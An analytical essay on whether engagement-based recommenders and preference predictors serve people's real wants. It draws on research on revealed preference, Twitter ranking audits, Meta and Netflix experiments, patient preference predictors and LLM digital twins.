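Companies that rank by engagement assume that what people choose shows what they want. Much of economics shares this assumption, which is known as revealed preference. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), researchers still mostly evaluate recommenders with measures such as click-through rate, which treat behaviour as the truth about satisfaction. The assumption has some merit. Someone who plays the same album every morning probably likes it, and what she does may be better evidence of her taste than what she tells a researcher.

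Inferring what people want from what they click fails fairly often, though. Ruth may open the app out of habit, before she wants to watch anything. She can choose only from the clips on her screen, so a click shows at most that she preferred that clip to the others there. She might have loved a documentary that never appeared. She may also watch something on impulse that she would rather not have started, or click on a clip by mistake because its title was misleading.

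Brown gives six explanations for a viewer who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two kinds, prefers the kind he skipped, or thinks both are a waste of time and wants a third kind. He may have watched it because he hated it. Or he may not have been watching at all because his spouse had started talking to him. The log records the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown traces the point to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can tell from seeing a smoker light up whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought economists needed other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

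Even purely random errors do harm, especially to people with unusual tastes. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer football and 30 prefer cooking, and that the signal from their clicks is right 65 per cent of the time for both groups. About 44 users will appear to prefer cooking, but only 19 or 20 of them do, and the rest are misclassified football fans. Football is still the best guess for all 44, so the system recommends it to everyone. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, shows that symmetric noise makes recommendations more concentrated than they would be with full information, and makes welfare more unequal between majority and minority. With other kinds of noise, concentration can go up or down.

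### How more use can mean less welfare

A platform can reduce random error by collecting more data. Impulse is harder to correct for, because a person who acts on the same impulse every night produces consistent data.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

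Kleinberg and colleagues model this mathematically. A user goes through a stream of items, and an impulsive "system 1" reacts to each one first. With probability *p*, which they call the moreishness of the content, the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

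A visit then has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second, she has had enough, but system 1 keeps her going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives:

*average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*average net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

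If the second figure would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
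| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.909 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |

A user's visits last 20 items whether the content holds her interest for longer or is as moreish as she will tolerate. She gains 20 in the first case and nothing in the second, but a platform that observes only how long people stay can't tell the two apart. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, engagement climbs steadily until one more small increase makes her delete the app.

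Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. As long as she still gains something from her visits, a little more moreishness makes them longer, so a platform seeking the longest visits keeps increasing it until she gains nothing.

Moreishness can be worth having if it comes with quality. Suppose the value of each item rises with its moreishness, *p*, as 2 + 0.4*p*. The net value of a visit then rises from 10 to a peak of 11 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to zero only at about *p* = 0.93. So a platform can't simply treat engagement as bad either. It has to know whether its content keeps people engaged mainly because it is moreish or because they value it.

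The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that their choices reveal what they want. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed from the same data would make the same mistake. Removing advertisements would not solve this problem, though critics who blame advertising for bad feeds may be right.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, which is close to Frankfurt's view of desires and open to similar objections. For example, someone who, on reflection, wants to watch only lectures may be wrong about what is good for him. They also assume that system 2 correctly foresees how an average visit will go, so nobody in the model keeps using an app that makes her worse off on average. That assumption looks optimistic. They note that the model leaves out how, in addiction,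 past consumption changes what a person gets from consuming or abstaining later. Since the model is theoretical, it can show that more use may mean less welfare but not how often it does.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users in the United States what they wanted to see. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets when they used Twitter.

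The comparison with followed accounts matters because people choose whom to follow, so if Ruth follows angry people, her angry feed is partly her own doing. The audit measured what the ranking added to that, in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores in the chronological timeline). The tweets the ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.47) and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 each). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, on the theory that platforms test for whatever brings people back.

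Participants said they wanted the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly more than those from the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences. That seems a little strong for the feed as a whole, which did no worse than the chronological one. But the extra time people spent came with almost no improvement in how well the feed matched what they said they wanted, and with a worse selection of political tweets.

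The researchers then tried ranking tweets by participants' survey answers. For each participant, they kept the ten highest-rated of the roughly twenty tweets in the survey. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline, but most of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When people say what they want, they may therefore ask for a feed that agrees with them. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided much of this, but it added an aim that users hadn't stated.

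The audit captured one moment under a formula that X has since replaced, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, which limits how far its results generalise. The engagement ranking had already selected half of the tweets available for the stated-preference timeline. Whom people follow also depends partly on what the ranking showed them earlier, so the chronological baseline doesn't purely reflect their own choices.

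Newer studies look at how to ask people what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then ten coins to divide among the posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when somebody engaged with low-quality news but gave such content one coin or less. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so a single coin is hardly a rejection. The test seems good enough for its main purpose of finding people to question about the gap, but it is a weak measure of how common the gap is.

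*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) has stronger evidence that the method matters. Participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted 48 per cent of the time, and a baseline feed not tailored to their answers 29 per cent of the time, with the rest neutral. When other participants specified their feed through a structured manual procedure, they preferred it 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people may need help to say what they want from a feed, though even after an interview more than a quarter of judgements favoured the baseline.

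### From preference to welfare

Even if a platform worked out what Ruth prefers, it would still need a reason to think that giving it to her is good for her. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the field has no coherent account of why it would be. The usual story is that recommenders estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this story is a moral justification. It assumes that people are better off when more of their preferences are satisfied, and that recommenders are justified because they bring this about.

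The justification holds only if people's choices show their preferences, and those preferences are of a kind whose satisfaction makes their lives go better. Khosrowi and Beck argue that most research on recommenders never states which preferences these are, and instead alludes to older economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have criticised for decades. They claim that the standard defence fails to show that recommenders are good for people, though they don't conclude that recommenders are bad. They propose a joint research programme with other disciplines to develop a better defence.

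Ruth's evening shows how either link can fail without the other. The link from behaviour to preference fails if she watched for two hours but did not prefer to, as may be the case. The link from preference to welfare can fail too, because she may sincerely prefer a conspiracy channel that she believes is accurate, and satisfying that preference would do her little good. Kleinberg and colleagues address only the first link. They infer preferences more carefully, then assume that getting what system 2 wants makes the user better off.

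People prefer their recommendations to a random selection of videos, and that is a real achievement. But nearly any ranking would pass that test, including one tuned to be as hard to stop watching as possible. The comparison can't help an engineer choose the weights, because that means choosing between rankings that both beat chance.

*Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) proposes that developers make social welfare the goal of learning and keep accurate prediction as the means. Developers would then at least have to write down what they count as welfare. Khosrowi and Beck's question would arise when somebody has to choose that definition.

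### Second-order desires and self-understanding

Brown judges recommenders by how they affect two parts of authenticity, a concept closely related to autonomy. A person has the first when she acts on desires she endorses on reflection, as Frankfurt proposed, and the second when she understands herself. Brown thinks feeds damage the first and can help with the second.

He argues that the design causes the damage. People mostly click and watch without deliberating, so a system that learns from clicks and viewing time will regularly frustrate Ruth's second-order desires.

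Brown goes too far when he sometimes calls this impossible. Behaviour includes more than viewing time. If Ruth sets a screen limit, taps "not interested" or deletes the app for a month, she leaves some evidence of what she wants to want. The Twitter audit also found that engagement ranking served people's stated wishes about as well as chronological order did. Behaviour therefore gives some information about what people want, though the signals are poor. Brown's argument holds well against systems that rank mainly by quick reactions, but less well against those that give real weight to deliberate acts.

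Brown's case for self-understanding goes beyond the example of the journalist who learned from her recommendations that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who consult algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that this is true only of people who simply defer to the algorithm. A person can treat a recommendation as a reason to ask herself a question, much as she might look at how parenthood went for people like her before deciding whether to have a child.

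The greater danger is that people misunderstand why a system shows them something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and distances herself from her relatives to correct a trait she may not have. But the system chose the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what they mean by "users like you", and in particular whether those users behave similarly or live nearby.

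He also sees a tension between his two aims. If people got only what they asked for, the journalist might never have seen the series that prompted her question. He suggests that the system tell people about the pattern and ask whether they want more of it. This seems right, and it would let a feed surprise Ruth without treating her reaction as a decision.

### Whether better measures solve the problem

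A natural response to these problems is that companies should measure what people want more accurately, and some have started to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a workshop where eighteen participants from platforms and research institutions agreed that signals other than engagement had much unrealised potential. They also saw serious obstacles, such as the small amount of survey data and the difficulty of trading one aim against another.

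*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Meta's earlier rules for guessing interest from behaviour had a precision of 48.3 per cent, which means that viewers said more than half of the videos marked as matches did not match their interests. The survey model reached 63.2 per cent. In a test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2 per cent.

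These improvements answer part of the objection from revealed preference. The survey model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it marks as a match, but more survey responses and better models should reduce that error rate.

Even with better measurement, a company still has to choose which question to ask, as later work at Meta shows. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large video feed. The questions were whether the video was worth the viewer's time, how far it matched her interests, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers judged each question by how much it helped to predict whether a person would come back the next day. Without a survey, their model was right 78 per cent of the time. The question about returning raised this to 83 per cent, and the other two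 added almost nothing. Meta then built the question about returning into its ranking.

Unsurprisingly, people's answers about whether they will return predict whether they do. The answers contain information that engagement lacks, and in a two-week trial the new ranking reduced reported content and taps of "not interested". But the question about whether the time was well spent lost out in a comparison that didn't measure whether it was. Ruth could truthfully answer that she is very likely to come back for more knife videos and still wish she weren't. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

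The company could ask Ruth a better question, such as whether she was glad the next morning. It would still have to decide how much weight to give her answer relative to her clicks, and what to do when something she is glad about harms somebody else. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) considers whether social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, could settle such questions in place of designers. It concludes that no method is free of values, because somebody has to choose what people will vote on. People may also misstate their preferences once they know their answers affect what they see.

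Surveys can correct a company's estimate of what Ruth wants and still leave the company to decide how to use it. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, ask why companies should get to decide this at all, and present a feed that users can inspect and change. If Ruth could set the survey weight herself, she might put it above 1.375 and get the fish lesson first, or leave it at zero because she enjoys quarrels about dishwashers.

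## Why predicting a choice is not the same as respecting it

Suppose a company solves all these measurement problems, and its model correctly predicts what Ruth would choose on reflection. The app shows her that item. She gets what she would have picked without the trouble of picking it, so it isn't obvious what she could complain about.

Suppose that Ruth's neighbour borrows her ladder while she is at work, certain that she would have agreed. He is right that she would have lent it gladly, but he has still taken it without permission, and she may reasonably mind a little. Correctly predicting her agreement did not give him the right to take the ladder, as her actual agreement would have. A person's choice can show others what that person wants, but it can also determine what they are allowed to do.

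Even if the model were perfect, Ruth would get her way only with the company's permission. Someone might object that she would still be in control, because if she had been going to choose something else, the model would have forecast that and the app would have shown her the other thing. But this control would last only as long as the company kept using its forecasts in that way. Ruth would be like the woman in Rubel, Castro and Pham's example who may vote only because her husband permits it.

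### Nine evenings in ten

Real models make mistakes, and an optimiser's mistakes fall in a particular place. Say that Ruth would pick a cooking clip on nine evenings in ten and a Portuguese lesson on the tenth, in no pattern that the model can detect. The app can show her only one item. If it shows cooking with probability *q*, it matches her choice with probability

*0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q*

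This rises steadily with *q*, so the best policy is to show cooking every time. Over 100 evenings, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Right on 90 cooking evenings | Right on 10 Portuguese evenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show cooking | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Show each in proportion | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Let Ruth pick | 90 | 10 | 100 |

An optimiser built to maximise its success rate therefore stops offering the lesson, although nobody at the company has decided that Ruth should give up Portuguese. All ten of its mistakes fall on the evenings when she would have departed from her habit.

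Showing each item in proportion is a poor remedy. The app would show the lesson on only one in ten of the evenings when Ruth would choose Portuguese, and for each of those it would also show the lesson on nine evenings when she would choose cooking. Better prediction also has limited benefit. If the model learns that the chance of a lesson rises to 40 per cent after Ruth talks to her cousin in Lisbon, the app still shows cooking, because cooking remains more likely. It shows the lesson only when the model puts the chance above half, and by then the lesson is the predictable choice.

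The example fits autoplay, which delivers one next item, better than it fits a screen of ten clips, where a lesson might still appear in seventh place. Some people would also be glad to lose the choice they would make on the tenth evening. If Daniel, the gambler who asked for a lock on his betting apps, would bet on one night in ten, an app that only ever showed him football would help him. But the calculation uses only the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so it removes a new interest in the same way as a relapse.

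### Choosing for unconscious patients

Medical ethicists have debated choosing by prediction in more detail than anyone else. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key treatment decision comes up. Somebody else, often a relative, must then try to choose as the patient would have. Relatives find this distressing, and in a review of studies using hypothetical cases, they misjudged what the patient wanted about a third of the time.

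In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate which treatments the patient would want. To build it, researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations and record characteristics such as their age, religion and education. Doctors and families could treat the estimate as something to discuss, a default that the family can overrule, or a stronger default that gives way only to compelling reasons.

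Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares such predictors with a puzzle from law. A blue bus has run a man over, and the Blue Bus Company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, although 99 per cent is far above the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Sharadin concludes that anyone who thinks bare statistics are a serious problem in court should also worry about using them to predict a patient's preferences.

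S. D. John objects that a prediction can rest on facts the person would not accept as reasons for the choice. Jane, for example, is elderly and has been an observant Catholic all her life. Her age and religion may both help predict which treatment she would want, but she might accept only her religion as a reason for choosing it. Using her age to predict her choice would then mean deciding her treatment partly on grounds she rejects.

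Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that the predictor uses Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for giving it to her. They imagine an unconscious patient, Tilquin, who disliked her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it in decisions about her. The predictor has a 75 per cent chance of naming the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 per cent chance if it does not. They think that although using her birthplace overrides a wish about how others decide for her, it serves her autonomy because it makes her life more likely to continue as she would have wanted. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds their defence convincing against the earlier objections but thinks wishes like Tilquin's still count against using the predictor.

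Patients mostly seem to side with the predictor's defenders. In the largest survey that Jardas et al. cite, nearly 80 per cent of people wanted the predictor used if it made relatives' judgements more accurate. But only 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow it over their family's objections.

The defence seems right for unconscious patients, but it depends on their being unconscious. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler argue that a predictor can't take a decision away from someone who can't make one. They answer the bus puzzle partly by pointing out that most of the cases they have in mind have no standard treatment for the statistics to displace. Ruth, by contrast, can decide what to watch, and her deciding is the default that a prediction could displace.

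### Making the prediction more personal

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds to the complaint about using other people's data. It proposes fine-tuning a large language model on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers, preferably with the patient's advance permission. Its example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a model trained on her own words might predict that she would want it.

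Some critics object that software can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that these critics hold software to a higher standard than they would hold a relative. If a husband correctly reports what his wife said she wanted, few people would complain that he doesn't fully understand why she wanted it.

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) deny that digital twins of patients respect the patients' autonomy. Both then helped to develop the first working predictor, a simpler model described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time and did better than the participants' partners.

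### When the person is awake

In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), Annoni argues that respecting a patient's autonomy means more than delivering the right treatment. One of his arguments is that if giving people what they would have chosen were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever there was good reason to think the patient would prefer it.

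In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) hold that a competent patient's current choices have clear priority, and that deception undermines those choices however well the treatment fits the patient's values. In their view, inferred values matter when the patient can no longer choose directly. Although they want to build the most ambitious predictor, they agree with their critic that it should not replace the decision of a patient who can still make one.

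Funer and Hempeler give two grounds for that priority. The first is that a patient's actual decision is better evidence of what she wants than an inference from her data, though this ground weakens as models improve. The second comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who describe written instructions for future treatment as "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who writes such instructions is making a decision, and a competent patient's consent at the time of treatment is likewise an act of will. This second ground does not weaken as models improve, because even an accurate prediction of her choice is not an act of hers.

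The two sides partly disagree about which element of autonomy matters. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests that prediction will seem futile to a doctor who thinks of autonomy as sovereignty, since the patient still decides nothing, but useful to one who cares whether treatment fits the patient's preferences. Enoch's work on hypothetical consent would suggest that a good prediction can help match treatment to those preferences without giving the patient sovereignty.

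The two concerns can also lead to different treatments. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that their predictor should aim at the patient's deeper values rather than at what she would have chosen. They would not withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. That is sensible while she is unconscious, but if she were awake and competent, she could refuse the needle and her doctors would have to accept it. A company that aimed at Ruth's deeper values rather than her actual choices would be deciding for her which of those choices were lapses.

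A forecast can still help someone who is able to decide for herself. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that their predictor draft a patient's advance instructions for her to correct and approve while she is well. This would save her effort and leave the decision to her. An app could similarly open with two tiles, cooking and Portuguese, and let Ruth tap one.

A recommender has to make some selections without asking the user, and most users surely welcome this. Nobody wants to choose ten clips from a billion unaided, and being asked fifty questions an evening would also be an imposition. The case for asking is strongest when one tap would settle the question and either the forecast leaves real doubt or the answer matters a good deal to the user.

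### Decisions about people and selections for them

The term "predictive optimisation" comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), who use it more narrowly than this report does. They apply it to systems that predict individuals' future outcomes and use the predictions to make decisions about them, such as whether a court releases a defendant before trial or a county investigates a family. They found 47 such applications and examined eight closely. Because the same seven flaws recurred, they argue that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them.

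Several of the flaws are just as serious in a feed. An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. If a court sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the bail can make reoffending more likely. Likewise, a correct forecast that Ruth will watch for two hours doesn't show that the app should aim for two hours. Developers also tend to predict what they can measure. One health programme used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for their needs, but people with poor access to care may have low costs despite great needs. Viewing time is a similar stand-in. Wang and colleagues also object that predictions work worse for some groups than for others. In a feed, those groups include people with unusual tastes.

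Other flaws matter less in a feed. Models trained on one population often fail on another, but a feed learns from its own users, and its mistakes usually do little harm. People also game predictions, though in a feed it is mostly the clip makers who do. It is far easier to forecast whether Ruth will finish a video than whether a student will drop out of college. But if a company trains a chatbot on predicted regret two years from now, that regret is as hard to forecast as anything on Wang and colleagues' list.

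The seventh flaw, that people can't easily contest the decision, is less serious for Ruth in one way and more serious in another. She can skip a clip in a second, whereas a defendant can't walk out of a bail hearing. But the defendant at least knows that the court has refused him bail, while Ruth never finds out about the lesson she wasn't shown.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates institutional decisions from online platforms on similar grounds. In a court or a hospital, officials use the software, and the people they decide about can only respond to the decision, appeal it or contest it. This imbalance is much of the case for presuming such systems illegitimate, so the presumption seems too strong for a cooking feed that Ruth can search, ignore or delete. The presumption becomes more plausible as users lose those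 options.

### How well models predict individuals

The argument so far applies even if models predict well. Their accuracy still matters, because a company that claims to know what Ruth would choose may know only what people like her usually choose.

The most direct tests use digital twins, which are language models given extensive information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. Two early studies reported high scores. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews, and Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, both teams compared the twins with how consistently participants answered the same questions a second time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park's best twins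 reached 86 per cent of that human benchmark on a general social survey. Toubia's twins averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, or about 88 per cent of the benchmark.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave Toubia's participants and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They scored each twin as 1 minus the gap between its answer and the person's, measured as a share of the whole scale, so 1 means perfect agreement. They also measured whether people who scored high on a question had twins who scored high too.

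| What the model received | Average accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Predictions based on hundreds of personal answers were barely more accurate than those based on fourteen demographic facts, and not much more accurate than those made with no information about the person. The personal answers did improve the correlation, but at 0.20 it was still low.

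Accuracy can be high even when individual prediction is this weak, because most people's answers are fairly close together. Suppose half of a group answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 6. A model that predicts 5 for everyone is off by one point each time, which gives an accuracy of 0.83, but it doesn't distinguish between any two people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues point out that shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove all the information about individuals. Across 12 reconstructed behavioural studies, they found that twins can reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differs from the average. Newer models and richer personal information improved some measures, but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data researchers needed.

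In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models did better with people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, they often gave middling answers, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. Giving the models more of a person's posts did not consistently help. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were old by the time the study appeared, so newer ones may do better.

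The most relevant test for persuasion systems is probably *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), in which models predicted how effective a particular person would find a message. Without personal information, the models predicted the person's exact rating 24 to 39 per cent of the time. Twins did so a little over 40 per cent of the time. The best combined method predicted the direction of the rating correctly in up to 72 per cent of cases, which could be enough to help a persuader choose between two messages even if the method often misses the exact score.

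These results don't show that feeds predict badly, because a twin has to answer questions its subject has never faced, while a video app predicts the same few actions thousands of times and soon gets feedback on each prediction. But the warning about averages applies to feeds too. The policy that always shows Ruth cooking videos is right 90 per cent of the time, and it contains no information about which evenings it will be wrong.

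### Friends and good waiters

Ruth's friends choose for her all the time by predicting what she wants, and she likes them for it. A waiter who has served her for years may put in her order for the fish as she sits down. If prediction is disrespectful, her friends and the waiter seem to be disrespecting her too.

Permission is one difference. Ruth has let the waiter do this, perhaps by saying "the usual" so often that he stopped asking, and she can withdraw that permission by telling him. She also gave the app some permission when she installed it, but she probably didn't agree to a particular objective and may not know what it is. A friend who buys her a surprise present doesn't ask permission either, but the present doesn't replace a choice Ruth was about to make.

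Ruth can also correct the waiter more easily than the app. The menu is still on the table, and if she says she would like the lamb tonight, he brings it and can tell whether she is bored with fish or just wants a change. When she swipes past a cooking clip, the app records the swipe but has to infer her reason. It gets no signal about the Portuguese lesson because she never had the chance to pick it.

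The waiter's mistakes also affect only the people he serves. If 100 million people each had a habit as strong as Ruth's, a platform that always showed the usual item would show it to ten million people every night who would have chosen something else. The number of people affected doesn't make any one of these small losses a serious wrong, but it does allow one company's rule to narrow what a whole population tries.

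Predictions also differ in whose aim they serve. A friend who brings the right wine wants Ruth to enjoy it. A waiter may want that too, but his restaurant may tell him to push whatever earns the most. If he used his knowledge of Ruth to sell her a second bottle she would regret, she would think less of him, however accurately he had predicted her choice. An engagement feed is closer to that waiter than to the friend.

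The comparison does show that choosing for someone by prediction is not wrong in itself. An app could have Ruth's clear permission, make it easy for her to say no, and aim for what she has said she wants. If she could still ask for the lamb, she would then have little more reason to object to the app than to the waiter.

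## How much feeds and chatbots change what people do

Ruth has little reason to object to an app's choices if they make no difference to what she does. We can't tell from her viewing history whether they do, because a good recommender mostly shows her things she might have watched anyway. To find out, researchers have to change a system's output for some randomly chosen people and compare them with others.

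There is good evidence that feeds and chatbots affect people's choices and attitudes, but very little on whether they affect lasting preferences. A choice is what someone watches, signs or gives while using the system. An attitude is what they say they think about a question, and a lasting preference is what they would still want after they stopped using the system.

### What personalisation adds on Netflix

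About 80 per cent of the hours people spend watching Netflix come from its recommendations, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). The recommendations may cause less of the viewing than that, because somebody who opens Netflix wanting a thriller would usually find one without help.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to estimate how much Netflix's recommendations affect what subscribers watch. Their model gives each title a score for each viewer that combines how well it fits the tastes she has shown so far, a bonus if the homepage features it, and chance. They fitted the model to five weeks of viewing by two million American subscribers. Netflix deliberately puts some randomness into its recommendations, so people with similar tastes see different titles. This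 let the researchers separate the effect of being featured from the effect of taste.

To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of a random set of other titles. Some people who would have watched a demoted title watched something else, and others watched nothing. The model's predictions of what those viewers would do instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

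The researchers then used the model to estimate how much engagement, here the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day, would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender. It would fall by 4 per cent with the kind of personalised method Netflix used ten years earlier, by 12 per cent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent if the titles were random. Even the largest of these falls is far below the 80 per cent figure. The estimates are simulations, since no subscriber in the experiment had a random homepage.

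Recommendations have a larger effect on which title people watch. If 1 in 1,000 average subscribers would watch a certain film today without seeing it featured on the homepage, then on the study's average figures, featuring it would raise that to about 3 in 1,000. About 30 in 1,000 of the people Netflix actually chooses to show it to would watch it, but about 16 in 1,000 of them would have watched it without the recommendation because they already liked that sort of film. Forecasting who is likely to watch therefore accounts for the increase from 1 to 16, and steering them with the recommendation accounts for the increase from 16 to 30.

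The model by Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, assumes that a recommendation adds the same bonus for every viewer, so it can't show whether some people are more easily influenced than others. The researchers decline to say whether the extra viewing is good for anyone.

Aridor and colleagues studied the effect of improving a recommender in a 2025 experiment with 8.5 million people. For 60 days, Netflix froze its system for some subscribers and kept updating it for others. The updates increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little evidence about other titles, and that better methods need less evidence. This fits Haupt's result that noisy signals make recommendations more concentrated. The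 shift is good for people with slightly unusual tastes, but it doesn't show that any one person's viewing became more varied, since a subscriber could move from a hit series to a dozen moderately popular programmes on the same subject.

### A campaign to send people to bed

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade its users to go to sleep, as the sleep company wants to do with Ruth. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. It stopped the boost for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

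*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use in the group with the boost rose by 14.75 per cent, and total use by 2.18 per cent. Only 18 per cent of that group received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the others, so the effect on the people the campaign reached must have been much larger, and Luo and colleagues estimate that their late-night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks later, late-night use across the whole group was still 3.6 per cent higher.

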